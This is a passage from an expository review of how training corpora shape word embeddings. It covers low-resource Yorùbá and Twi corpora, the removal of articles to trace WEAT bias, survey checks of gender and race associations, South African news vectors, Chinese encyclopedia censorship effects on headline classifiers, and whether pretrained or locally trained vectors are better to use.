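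The human ratings also come mostly from English speakers. The translators kept the original numbers unless the words in a pair were clearly related differently in the new language, as with *soap* and *opera*, which are unrelated in Twi. Twi also has one word, *sika*, for both *money* and *currency*. Every model was scored against the same ratings, so the comparison between good and bad training text is still valid, but a score of 0.39 may understate how well the vectors match a Yorùbá speaker's own judgments.

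Curated text also helped a contextual model. Google's multilingual BERT scored 27 out of 100 at finding names and dates in Yorùbá news, compared with 66 on the same task in English. Further training on Yorùbá text raised the Yorùbá score to 56, or to 60 when the model also used a Yorùbá vocabulary.

### Lost tone marks

Yorùbá distinguishes words by tone. Writers mark a high tone with an acute accent and a low tone with a grave one, and usually leave the middle tone unmarked. A dot below a letter shows a different sound. Six common words therefore differ only in their marks:

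- *owó*, money
- *ọwọ́*, hand
- *ọwọ̀*, broom
- *òwò*, business
- *ọ̀wọ̀*, honour
- *ọ̀wọ́*, group

Many people type without the marks because they are hard to enter on their keyboards, and all six words become *owo*. A static embedding has only one vector for *owo*, so it mixes the neighbours of the words for money, hand and broom. When only some texts in a corpus have the marks, *owó* (money) and *owo* also count as separate words. The uses of the word for money are then split between them, which makes each vector less reliable. This may be why noisy news text enlarged the Yorùbá vocabulary without improving the score.

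Twi is also tonal, but its standard spelling has no tone marks, so even clean text doesn't distinguish words that differ only in tone. *Me papa aba* can mean that the speaker is in a good mood or that the speaker's father has arrived. Twi also has two main written dialects, Asante and Akuapem, which spell the ends of many words differently, so training on a mixed corpus may produce two vectors for one word.

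Alabi and colleagues got their best Twi result, 0.44, by training on 742,000 selected tokens with a method that learns several vectors for each letter, depending on its position in the word. The same method scored 0.38 with 16 million noisy tokens. With fastText the two corpora scored the same, so the advantage of the smaller one depends on the method.

### A corpus made of scripture

The "clean" Twi corpus was the Bible. The rest of the Twi text came from Jehovah's Witnesses, except for a few thousand words from Wikipedia. The Yorùbá collection was more varied, with tweets, blogs, news and two novels by D. O. Fagunwa. But by the researchers' token counts, religious text still made up about three quarters of the small clean Yorùbá corpus and about 90 percent of the full collection.

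Curation therefore replaced one skew with another. A Twi vector for *father* learned from the Bible would reflect many passages about God and the patriarchs. The Twi text is a translation of ancient writings, so it doesn't show how Ghanaians describe their own families or neighbours. A WEAT run on these vectors would measure associations in scripture. WordSim-353 cannot reveal this, because it only checks whether related words lie close together. For a developer who wants to sort Twi headlines, though, a vocabulary learned from the Bible is probably much more useful than 935 words from Wikipedia.

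The same skew affects new web corpora. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that most of the data available for training detectors of small languages is religious text, and that the detector GlotLID tends to favour religious pages when classifying web text. A detector trained on scripture may miss conversations and sales posts in the same language.

Researchers would also struggle to repeat the best Yorùbá result. More than 80 percent of the tokens used to produce it came from JW300, a collection of text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list JW300 among the data sets that researchers are no longer allowed to use.

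### How much text there is now

Languages are still represented very unevenly on the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
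| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

German has about 20 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Hindi accounts for about 0.2 percent of Common Crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), and Malayalam for 0.017 percent of one crawl. Such figures depend on how the text is counted. Common Crawl counts each page by its main language, using a detector that can identify 160 languages, so most of the world's 7,000 languages cannot appear in its table. W3Techs (2026) counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.7 percent.

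African languages make up less than 0.5 percent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large non-English web corpus, as Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) report in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. Moroccan Arabic and Afrikaans have the most among them. Of the 341 active Wikipedias in June 2025, 53 were in African languages.

For training an embedding, the amount of text in a language matters more than the language's share of the web, and the larger African languages now have a good deal of text. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) lists 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili and almost 1 billion of Amharic from three collections, although some pages may appear in more than one. The Swahili total is nearly half the size of the English text used to train the smallest 2014 GloVe set. Someone who needs Swahili vectors today could train them on far more text than Alabi and colleagues had for Yorùbá.

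Researchers have mostly used this text to train larger models. In *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, Adelani (2022) found that word embeddings were of limited use for identifying names in African-language text. He saw more promise in multilingual language models and adapted one to 17 African languages. In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025) improved testing by assembling 38 data sets in 59 languages for judging models that embed whole texts, but these data sets do not test static word vectors directly.

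Smaller languages may have to wait much longer. Adelani attributes the shortage of text to the colonial suppression of African languages, weak government support since then, and a lack of spell-checkers and suitable keyboards. Google has released a phone keyboard that helps with typing, but Adelani expects it to take years before many languages have much text online.

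## How much do the associations depend on the corpus?

Better training text greatly improved the vectors for Yorùbá and Twi, which have little text online. The choice of corpus also affects associations in English and Chinese, even though both have billions of words of text. Gender associations are roughly the same across large English corpora, but racial associations vary much more. In Chinese, two encyclopedias produce different associations for words about freedom and protest.

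### Removing a thousand articles

One way to find out what a corpus contributes is to delete part of it and retrain. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues did this with New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. They trained GloVe vectors and used a WEAT to compare how science and arts words associate with male and female words. The effect size was 1.14, meaning science words were more strongly associated with male words than arts words were. They then looked for the articles that contributed most to this score.

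Retraining the vectors once for every article would have taken far too long, so they estimated each article's effect. Each article adds its own counts to GloVe's co-occurrence table, so deleting an article means subtracting its counts. If the neighbours' vectors stay fixed, the change in each word's own vector can be estimated separately:

wᵢ′ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ (gᵢ′ − gᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the word's original vector and wᵢ′ is the estimate after the deletion. The term gᵢ is the slope of GloVe's error at the original vector, and gᵢ′ is the slope at the same point without the article's counts. Hᵢ measures how quickly the slope changes as the vector moves. The program needs to update only the words in the WEAT's four lists. The article's contribution is the old score minus the new one. When the researchers deleted groups of articles and retrained, the estimates closely matched the results (r² of at least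 0.985).

Deleting the 1,000 articles that most raised the score (0.07 percent of the corpus) reversed it, so that science words leaned female. Deleting the top 10,000 (under 1 percent) cut the score of a word2vec model trained on the same newspaper from 1.35 to 0.11. The vectors did as well as before on analogy questions, so a developer who checked only their general quality would have missed the change. In a smaller corpus, Simple English Wikipedia, deleting ten articles lowered the score by 40 percent.

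Only 2 of 36 random deletions of articles changed a score significantly, compared with 38 of 40 targeted ones. A WEAT score can therefore stay about the same after many articles are lost at random, but change after a small selective loss. Filters and archives also lose text selectively, but not according to its effect on a WEAT score, so the reversal is a worst case rather than a prediction.

Most of the influential articles had predictable subjects. Obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences raised the score, and an article about the pay and recognition of women in astronomy lowered it. But some of the most influential articles used synonyms instead of the listed science or arts words, so a search for the listed words would miss them.

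Many of the articles also contained *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest words in their lists. The rarer a listed word was, the further its position shifted when articles were removed. Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a WEAT by adding or removing a few documents that contain its rarest words.

### Four corpora and one survey

Deleting articles can show that a score is fragile, but researchers need to compare the score with something outside the text to tell which version is right. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) used a survey for this in *The Geometry of Culture*. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 words, including jobs, foods, sports, kinds of music and first names, on three scales from 0 to 100: feminine to masculine, working class to upper class, and white to African American.

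To find the matching scale in an embedding, they subtracted the vectors of opposites, such as *man* − *woman* and *he* − *she*, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction that runs from female to male. The cosine similarity between *steak* and this direction shows how masculine *steak* is in the embedding. The table gives the correlation between these similarities and the survey ratings.

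| Vectors | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News (word2vec) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Common Crawl (GloVe) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia (fastText) | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Google Books, 2000 to 2012 (word2vec) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The models differ in training method as well as text, so the fairest comparison is between the two word2vec models. Going from news to books lowers the correlation by 0.10 for gender and by 0.53 for race, to 0.17, which could easily be due to chance across so few words. Someone who used the book vectors to study race would have found almost no sign of Americans' actual associations.

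Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that technical reports and scientific books contain few stories in which race comes up. They had also converted the books to lower case, which left them with four pairs of opposites for race instead of six. A third cause may be that three of the 59 survey words, *Aaliyah*, *Shanice* and *hiphop*, were too rare in the books to get a vector. *Aaliyah* and *Shanice* were two of the survey's only three distinctively Black first names. Removing words from one end of a scale usually lowers a correlation, so the gaps in the corpus probably weakened the test as well as the vectors.

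Kozlowski and colleagues nevertheless argue that the make-up of Google Books matters less for embeddings than for word counts. They say a word's vector moves only if people write about it differently, not just more often. Later experiments with shuffled text showed that frequency alone can move a vector. Kozlowski and colleagues' own results support their argument for gender but not for race.

Even the Google News figure for race combines very different results for different kinds of words. The researchers took pairs of words whose survey ratings clearly differed and checked whether the vectors put each pair in the same order. On race, the vectors matched the survey order for all the pairs of first names and 94 percent of the pairs of music genres. Guessing would match about 50 percent, but the vectors matched only 52 percent for clothes and 36 percent for occupations, which are among the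 words researchers most often test for bias.

### Why gender is easier to detect than race

Other researchers have found the same gap. Garg and colleagues' vectors had a correlation with surveys of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity, according to Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* To explain the gap, Joseph and Morgan asked 247 people about 57 labels for people, such as *doctor*, *mother* and *thug*, using 17 scales. Respondents judged whether people with each label tended to be good or bad, strong or weak, young or old, and male or female. They also estimated what percentage were white, Black, Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern, and rated how strongly the label made them think of institutions such as medicine or the family.

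They then tried to recover the answers from 12 sets of pretrained vectors, using several word lists and formulas. The average correlation, including results from three older surveys, was only 0.32. A poor choice of vectors could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, though much of that loss came from vectors with fewer than 300 numbers. Nine of the 12 sets gave the top result on at least one scale, so a developer cannot pick one set that best reflects public opinion in general.

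How well the embeddings recovered a belief depended more on the subject of the belief than on the vectors or the formula. The embeddings did better on scales where the ratings of the 57 labels varied more, with a correlation of 0.91 between the spread of the ratings and the embeddings' performance.

Suppose an embedding places every label with a random error of 10 points. If the true ratings for gender have a standard deviation of 30 points, their correlation with the embedding's placements will be about 30/√(30² + 10²), or 0.95. If the true ratings for race have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation will be about 5/√(5² + 10²), or 0.45. The embedding is equally accurate in both cases, but the correlation is lower for race because the true ratings vary less relative to the error.

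Joseph and Morgan point out that a different list of labels could reverse the finding that embeddings capture gender better than race. If the labels carried strong racial associations but no gender, embeddings might capture race better. The finding also depends partly on vocabulary, because English has many common pairs like *he* and *she* but few clear opposites for race.

For each scale, Joseph and Morgan then took the best available combination of vectors, word list and formula, and checked individual beliefs. The vectors put labels in the right order in about 75 percent of comparisons. They were nearly perfect for extreme beliefs, which respondents usually agree on, and much less reliable for moderate ones. On the scale for Black, the vectors correctly placed *criminal* and *thug*, the two labels that respondents thought most likely to be Black (47 and 42 percent), against every other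 label. The vectors did badly on *liberal*, and the researchers could not explain why.

An embedding will probably reproduce a crude stereotype of a small community if most writers share it, but it is much less likely to reproduce milder or more varied opinions. This is a problem for anyone studying such a community, especially since many writers may have no settled opinion of a group they rarely mention.

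### Who answered the surveys

A high correlation means that the vectors match the answers of the people who took the survey. Kozlowski and colleagues recruited their respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half had a degree, compared with 31 percent of American adults in census data, and their average age was 34 instead of 47. African Americans made up 6.5 percent of the sample (about 26 people), roughly half their share of the population.

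The researchers weighted the answers by race, sex and education to match the population, and reported that this made little difference. But weighting only makes the same 26 people count for more. Even with perfect weighting, the average would mostly reflect white people's opinions, because 78 percent of the census sample is white. The correlation of 0.70 for race therefore measures how closely the associations learned from Google News match a mostly white public's opinions about which things seem Black. Leaving Black writers out of the corpus would not necessarily lower that correlation, and might raise it.

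Kozlowski and colleagues give an example of a mistaken public belief that also appears in the vectors. Music historians trace techno to Black artists in Detroit in the 1980s, but the survey respondents placed it towards the white end of the scale, and its position in the Google News vectors was also towards that end.

Joseph and Morgan did not record who answered their questions about beliefs. They assumed that any group of native English speakers living in the United States could represent American culture, which is a common assumption in this kind of psychology, though they note many counterexamples. The assumption may do little harm for *nurse* or *judge*, but it is much harder to defend for beliefs about a minority, whose members may disagree with everyone else. Neither study compares the vectors with Black respondents' answers alone, so neither can show whether any of these corpora reflects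 how Black Americans see themselves.

### Race in South African news

South Africa is a useful place to test embeddings made elsewhere, because most of its people are Black and its press has a different history. In *The news in black and white*, Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus (2025) trained word2vec on articles about COVID-19 vaccination from 76 South African news sources. They found consistent racial bias in how the articles covered social and economic matters. The results for health were weaker and mixed, and the researchers think these results probably depend on the corpus.

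The vectors depend on which articles they were trained on, so only the training program is free of built-in assumptions about race, although *The news in black and white* describes such embeddings as unbiased by design but able to reveal hidden bias. Articles about a vaccination campaign, for example, may link race and poverty differently from the rest of the news. Pooling 76 sources also hides differences between them. *Tracing Bias to Its Sources* describes an attempt to identify the outlets responsible for bias, using ten models trained on different resamples of about 27,000 articles.

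Measuring race in a new country also requires choosing new names. *Anchoring race* (2026) compared several sets of names in word vectors trained on Google News, South African news and Wikipedia. Directions built from sub-Saharan African and European names were more stable and worked better across the three embeddings than the alternatives, and they came closest to human ratings. American names generalised less well. A name that readers in Chicago associate with Black Americans may be rare in a Johannesburg newspaper, or may indicate only that the person is American.

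African and European names also have a drawback, because the human raters judged how strongly each name suggested Africa or Europe, which is not quite the same as race. A Nigerian surname may mark someone as a foreigner in South African news, and most Black Americans do not have one.

Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus used these names again in *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) to test whether ordinary words lie halfway between the two groups. They chose 180 everyday words, such as the names of tools and places, that raters had on average judged to have little or no connection with race, though individual raters often disagreed. They then measured each word's position in three embeddings, where zero is neutral and a negative number means the word is closer to the European names.

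The average was −0.31 in Wiki-News, a general-purpose fastText model trained on Wikipedia and news, and −0.04 in both Google News and the South African vectors. In Wiki-News, at least 99 percent of the words fell on the European side. The researchers had expected Wiki-News to show the weakest lean and the two news models the strongest.

*Whose Centre Holds?* interprets this lean as a sign that whiteness is the unstated norm in English text. Word frequency explained less than 17 percent of the variation in the words' positions. When the researchers switched to rare everyday words, the lean remained strong in Wiki-News, almost vanished in the South African vectors, and turned slightly towards the African names in Google News. The Wiki-News finding is therefore fairly solid, but the other two depend on the choice of words.

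The explanation is less certain. Pleasant and unpleasant words also fell mostly on the European side in Wiki-News. When nearly every word leans the same way, the cause could be a general skew in the vectors rather than writers' views of Africans. The researchers suggest that the relatively small Wiki-News corpus and the mostly white Wikipedia editors may be responsible. Size is unlikely to be the reason, because the Wiki-News vectors were trained on 16 billion tokens and the South African vectors on only 1.3 million articles.

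Two corpora can also give a word the same race score for different reasons, which makes their scores harder to compare. The score combines closeness to African names with closeness to European names. In the same study, differences in closeness to the African names largely determined the score in Google News, while differences in closeness to the European names did so in the South African vectors. These patterns held in all 1,000 trials with random subsets of the names.

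The South African vectors are at least as practical to use as the American ones. In *A word embedding trained on South African news data*, Mafunda, Schuld and colleagues (2022) found that the vectors performed about as well as GloVe, and released them for anyone to download.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

In China, the government affects which texts are available for training. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared vectors trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia with vectors trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. The government has blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015. Baidu Baike's size makes it attractive to developers. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia.

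Baidu Baike's staff review every edit before it appears, and editors must register under their real names. Entries on politics and national leaders may cite only government media. Some subjects have no entry, including the "June 4th Incident", a name for the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the protest movement, the site returned an error.

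Yang and Roberts used word2vec vectors that other researchers had trained on both encyclopedias with the same settings. They chose ten topics and found words for most of them by taking the 50 nearest neighbours of a central word, such as *election*, in each embedding. Native speakers then removed words that did not fit. For historical events and for people the party denounces, Yang and Roberts used names instead.

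They used the WEAT's formula to measure how positive or negative each word's associations were, with two sets of attributes. One set followed the party's own propaganda and contrasted words for stability and prosperity with words for chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese words. In the table, a negative number means that the topic has more negative associations in the Baidu Baike vectors than in the Wikipedia ones. An asterisk marks a difference in the expected direction with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less.

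| Topic | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| Dissidents and other denounced figures | −0.91* | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73* |
| Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27* |
| Figures the party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* |

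Effect sizes above 0.8 usually count as large. Democracy had more negative associations in Baidu Baike on both measures, and the Communist Party had much more positive ones. Freedom and collective action, such as protests and petitions, had more negative associations only when measured against the propaganda words. Yang and Roberts found a broadly similar pattern when they compared Wikipedia with the party newspaper, *People's Daily*.

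The result for dissidents is weak and contradictory. Compared with Chinese Wikipedia, the embeddings trained on Baidu Baike associated their names much more negatively when tested with the propaganda words, but more positively when tested with the general ones. Yang and Roberts suggest that the censored text contains too little about these people to give their names a clear position in the embeddings. Chinese Wikipedia had more links than Baidu Baike to the pages of two thirds of the 18 figures, although it was 16 times smaller.

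That explains a missing result better than a reversed one. The test was one-sided, and its p-value of 0.99 means that a test in the opposite direction would have found a significant difference. The few remaining passages may be neutral or about other people with the same names, or the rarity of the names may have shifted their vectors. In any case, censors can make an embedding look less hostile to dissidents by removing mentions of them from the training text. Someone who checked the Baidu Baike vectors for prejudice against dissidents might wrongly conclude that there was little to worry about.

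Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopedias differ in other ways, including their size, and censorship also affects who becomes an editor and what editors know. They treat Wikipedia as the closest approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but the block has shaped Wikipedia too. An earlier block, in 2005, reduced contributions even from people outside mainland China, who had lost part of their audience. Many of the remaining editors presumably live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or elsewhere outside the mainland, and their views may differ from those of people who live there.

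### What happened to the headlines

Yang and Roberts then tested whether these differences affect a downstream task. They trained programs to label Chinese news headlines as positive or negative, using about 2,600 headlines that the research team had labelled. The programs represented each headline by the average of its words' vectors and skipped any word that had no vector. Only the source of the vectors varied. They tested the programs on about 9,200 other headlines containing words from the ten topics.

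With each of three kinds of classifier, the two sets of vectors were almost equally accurate:

| Classifier | Baidu Baike | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical method) | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Support vector machine | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| TextCNN (a small neural network) | 82.8% | 81.6% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose Baidu Baike, but the two versions made different mistakes. The next table shows how much more positively the Baidu Baike version rated headlines on each topic than the Wikipedia version did. If a negative label counts as 0 and a positive one as 1, a value of −0.13 means that the Baidu Baike version called 13 more headlines in every 100 negative. Asterisks again mark p-values of 0.05 or less.

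| Topic | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.13* | −0.06* | −0.04* |
| Democracy | −0.08* | −0.05* | −0.04 |
| Elections | −0.11* | −0.06* | −0.02 |
| Collective action | −0.13* | −0.07* | −0.05* |
| Dissidents and other denounced figures | −0.04* | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Figures the party praises | 0.06* | 0.06* | 0.06* |

The other four topics showed little or no difference. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. With Naive Bayes, the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers called it positive. The Wikipedia version made mistakes too. It labelled a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture as positive, while the Baidu Baike version and the human labellers called it negative.

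The gap was smaller with TextCNN than with Naive Bayes for freedom, democracy, elections and collective action, but not for the figures the party praises. A better classifier may rely less on any attitudes the vectors contain, but it is not a complete solution.

### Whether a bias score predicts the harm

These results seem to conflict with the 2020 finding by Goldfarb-Tarrant and co-authors that WEAT scores did not predict bias in tasks such as matching pronouns to people. In the Chinese case, the scores predicted bias fairly well. Across the ten topics, the published effect sizes correlate with the shifts in the headline labels at 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the attribute words and the classifier. Ten topics are too few for a precise figure, but the correlation is clearly positive.

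The two findings are compatible, because the Chinese test was unusually likely to show a link between the association scores and a system's output. Yang and Roberts measured whether words lay closer to positive or negative terms, then used a classifier to sort headlines into positive and negative. The classifier worked from averaged word vectors, so a shift in the vector for *democracy* could affect the label almost directly. Working out whom a pronoun refers to depends much less on whether a word is pleasant, and a system trained to do this can learn to ignore some of the information in the vectors.

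Goldfarb-Tarrant and co-authors' result does not show that the choice of corpus is harmless. In the Chinese experiment, changing the corpus changed how the classifiers labelled headlines on particular topics, while overall accuracy stayed nearly the same. Yang and Roberts found the difference only because they collected up to 100 headlines for each politically sensitive word. The classifiers' training headlines came from a general news collection, and a test on more headlines from that collection would probably have included too few about protests or dissidents to reveal the difference.

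It is also unclear how to correct the vectors. Researchers who try to remove gender bias usually aim to place *doctor* equally close to *he* and *she*. Yang and Roberts ask what the equivalent would be for attitudes to democracy or surveillance, and find no clear answer. They suggest that a corpus would be unbiased if nobody had excluded ideas from it in advance, but concede that it is hard to work out afterwards which views are missing.

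## What is the case for reusing a pretrained embedding by default?

Developers who download an embedding inherit its corpus, as the Chinese headlines showed, but training one locally on a small collection of text often gives vectors that change noticeably when a researcher runs the same program again. A downloaded file costs nothing, is ready at once and is the same for everyone. It may also be better. When two political scientists asked people to judge lists of related words, they generally preferred those from a downloaded GloVe file to those from a model trained on two decades of speeches in Congress.

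### Small collections give unstable vectors

Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tested how much a word's neighbours depend on chance. They used six collections of a size social scientists often use, including a year of New York Times music coverage, two Reddit forums and the opinions of two US federal appeals courts. For each collection and each of four training methods, they trained 50 models on the same documents in the same order, 50 on the documents in random order, and 50 on bootstrap samples.

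A program makes a bootstrap sample by drawing documents at random, possibly with repeats, until it has as many as the original collection. Any one sample leaves out about 37 percent of the original documents. Sampling this way imitates how chance affects which documents end up in a collection.

Changing the order made little difference, but the bootstrap samples made word similarities vary more under every method. The opinions of the Ninth Circuit court contain about 20 million words, yet the neighbours of *pregnancy* changed substantially between samples. One word2vec model put *viability*, *abortion* and *fetus* near it, another put *incarceration* and *visit* there, and a third put *abdomen*, *stepfather* and *grandmother*. No word appeared in the top ten of all seven lists that Antoniak and Mimno printed. Depending on the sample, someone who trained a single model could have written about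 judges' views on abortion or about pregnant prisoners.

Randomness in training can change an embedding even when the documents stay the same. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained three word2vec models on the same New York Times arts articles with different random starting vectors. On average, two of these models shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of *international*. In another collection, many words that occurred 100 to 200 times were also unstable. GloVe was more stable than word2vec.

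Neither team concluded that researchers should download pretrained vectors. Wendlandt and colleagues recommend training on text from the field under study whenever possible. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over about 20 bootstrap samples, which gave stable results in every case they tried and shows how uncertain each similarity is. But averaging adds no new text, so if the margin of error is still wide after 20 runs, the collection is too small to answer the question. Downloaded vectors have some random variation too, but their users cannot measure it because they have only one version.

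### The test on political speech

*Word Embeddings* (Spirling and Rodriguez, 2019) compares pretrained and local vectors for research on politics. This draft gives the detailed results, and the final version, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2022, has the same main conclusion.

Their main corpus was the Congressional Record from 1991 to 2011, with 1.4 million documents and 340 million words. They trained 250 GloVe models on it, ten for each of 25 combinations of vector length and window size (the number of neighbouring words the program counts on each side). They compared these with the 2014 GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire.

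They first checked how similarly the models ranked words. For each query word, such as *welfare*, they ranked the shared vocabulary by similarity to that word in each model, then correlated the rankings. The correlations between pretrained and local models were generally above 0.65 for ten political words and above 0.4 for 100 random words.

They then ran what they called a "Turing test", after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's:

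1. One hundred workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote ten words that they associated with each of ten prompts: *democracy*, *freedom*, *equality*, *justice*, *immigration*, *abortion*, *welfare*, *taxes*, *republican* and *democrat*. The ten most common answers to each prompt became the human list.
2. The ten nearest neighbours of the same prompt in an embedding became the machine list.
3. Other workers, about 135 for each comparison, saw a prompt with one word from each list and chose the word that better fitted the prompt's meaning.
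4. The researchers turned the choices into a score:

score = (probability that a judge chooses the machine's word) / 0.5

A score of 1 means the judges had no preference, and a score below 1 means they preferred the human list. A word on both lists counted as a tie.

Pretrained GloVe averaged 0.86, so judges chose its word about 43 times in 100. The local model averaged 0.69, or about 35 times in 100. (Elsewhere in the draft, Spirling and Rodriguez put GloVe's average at 80 percent of human performance.) When judges compared the two embeddings directly, they generally preferred GloVe, although not for every prompt, and many results were close.

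Spirling and Rodriguez also studied speeches in the British Parliament since 1935, State of the Union addresses since 1790, and debates in the Spanish and German legislatures, and report nearly the same lessons. But pretrained and local models agreed less on the State of the Union addresses and on random words in Spanish. The addresses contain only 2 million words, so the lower agreement could reflect noise in the local models as well as older usage that GloVe lacks. The researchers found no ready-made German vectors, although Facebook's vectors for 157 languages included German, so they compared only local German models with one another. They compared human and machine word lists only for the American prompts.

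### A closer contest in Sweden

The Congressional test compared a general embedding with one trained only on the speeches under study. Fredén, Johansson and Saynova (2024), in *Word embeddings on ideology and issues from Swedish parliamentarians' motions*, tried an approach between the two. They studied motions (proposals from individual members of parliament) by the Social Democrats and the Moderates. They considered the motions, at 17 million and 21 million words, too little text to train an embedding from scratch.

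They therefore began with two embeddings. They downloaded one that had been trained on general Swedish text, and trained the other themselves on 160 million words of other parliamentary documents. They then continued training copies of both on each party's motions, using ten bootstrap samples, and compared the 20 nearest neighbours of ten political words. With the downloaded vectors, *solidarity* was near *peace* and *welfare* for the Social Democrats and near *security* and *stability* for the Moderates. With the parliamentary vectors, the neighbours sometimes included rarer terms, such as *polarization*.

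Fredén and colleagues conclude that the downloaded vectors gave more reliable results and clearer ideological differences, and they recommend starting with them for most work. Their figures support a weaker claim about reliability. For each list, they counted the neighbours that were clearly closer to the query than the twentieth word was. The totals were 201 for the downloaded vectors and 197 for the parliamentary ones. For *equality*, *solidarity* and *justice*, the parliamentary vectors did better, by 58 to 46. The overall results were nearly equal, which still favours downloading because it saved the work of collecting 160 million words.

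In the same experiment, the two parties' word lists overlapped heavily after the usual five training passes over the motions, because the vectors had barely moved from where they started. The researchers needed 50 passes to bring out the differences. Someone who kept the standard setting could have wrongly reported that the parties used these words in much the same way.

### When labelled examples are scarce

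A developer might also download vectors to use as input to another system, because that system may have too few training examples of its own to learn what most words mean.

Qi, Sachan and colleagues (2018), in *When and Why are Pre-trained Word Embeddings Useful for Neural Machine Translation?*, tested this with translated TED talks. They trained small translation systems that started with either random vectors or fastText vectors that others had trained on each language's Wikipedia. The table shows the effect of using pretrained vectors for the language being translated into English. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

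| Source language | Sentence pairs | BLEU, random start | BLEU, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 4,509 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Azerbaijani | 5,946 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Galician | 10,017 | 2.2 | 13.2 |
| Portuguese | 51,785 | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Turkish | 182,450 | 14.9 | 17.6 |
| Russian | 208,106 | 18.5 | 21.2 |

With pretrained vectors, the Galician system went from repeating stock phrases to producing recognisable translations. The vectors added about three or four points for the three larger languages, but the Belarusian and Azerbaijani systems remained useless. When Qi and colleagues cut the larger data sets to a half, a quarter and an eighth, the gain was greatest where the system without pretrained vectors scored about 3 or 4. They call this a "sweet-spot", where there is very little training data but enough for the system to learn something. Ding and Duh (2018), in *How Do Source-side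 Monolingual Word Embeddings Impact Neural Machine Translation?*, also found that pretrained vectors were especially helpful when translated text was limited.

For the two languages with the least data, examples from a related language helped more. Without any pretrained vectors, adding Turkish sentence pairs raised the Azerbaijani score to 5.4, and adding Russian pairs raised the Belarusian score to 10.0. Using pretrained vectors as well lowered the Belarusian score to 7.9. Translation systems have changed a lot since 2018, so the scores themselves are dated, but they still give reason not to assume that pretrained vectors help most where data are scarcest.

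The advantage of pretrained embeddings can disappear when a system has enough labelled examples to learn what it needs from them. *Contextual Embeddings* (Arora, May and colleagues, 2020) reports that a system for finding names in news articles scored 92.1 with GloVe and 85.7 with random vectors, which carried no information about meaning. But on heavily optimised tasks at a large technology company, where labelled examples were abundant, GloVe and random vectors were both competitive with contextual embeddings.

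Training on the task can also correct unstable vectors. Wendlandt and colleagues built a program that labels words by part of speech. It was 85.0 percent accurate when the word vectors stayed fixed and 95.5 percent accurate when training could adjust them, and training generally changed the unstable vectors most. A researcher who reads associations straight from a downloaded file skips this training, so the unstable vectors stay uncorrected.

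### Comparable results and less work

Reusing a file also makes research easier to check, as Caliskan and colleagues argued. *The presence of occupational structure in online texts based on word embedding* (2020) used public vectors partly for this reason. If two teams use the same file and get different results, they can rule out the training text as the cause.

The disadvantage is that studies that share an embedding also share its gaps. If 20 studies measure an association in the same GloVe file, their agreement is weak evidence that the association exists outside that file's corpus, because it is closer to one observation repeated 20 times than to 20 separate observations.

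Researchers also cannot compare groups using a shared static file alone. Spirling and Rodriguez give the example of asking whether *immigrants* lies closer to *hardworking* among liberals than among conservatives. A downloaded file has one vector for each word, so the distance is the same for both groups. The researcher must train on each group's text or adapt the vectors to it. *Embedding Regression Models for Context-Specific Description and Inference* describes one method, which combines pretrained vectors with a small sample of a word's local uses.

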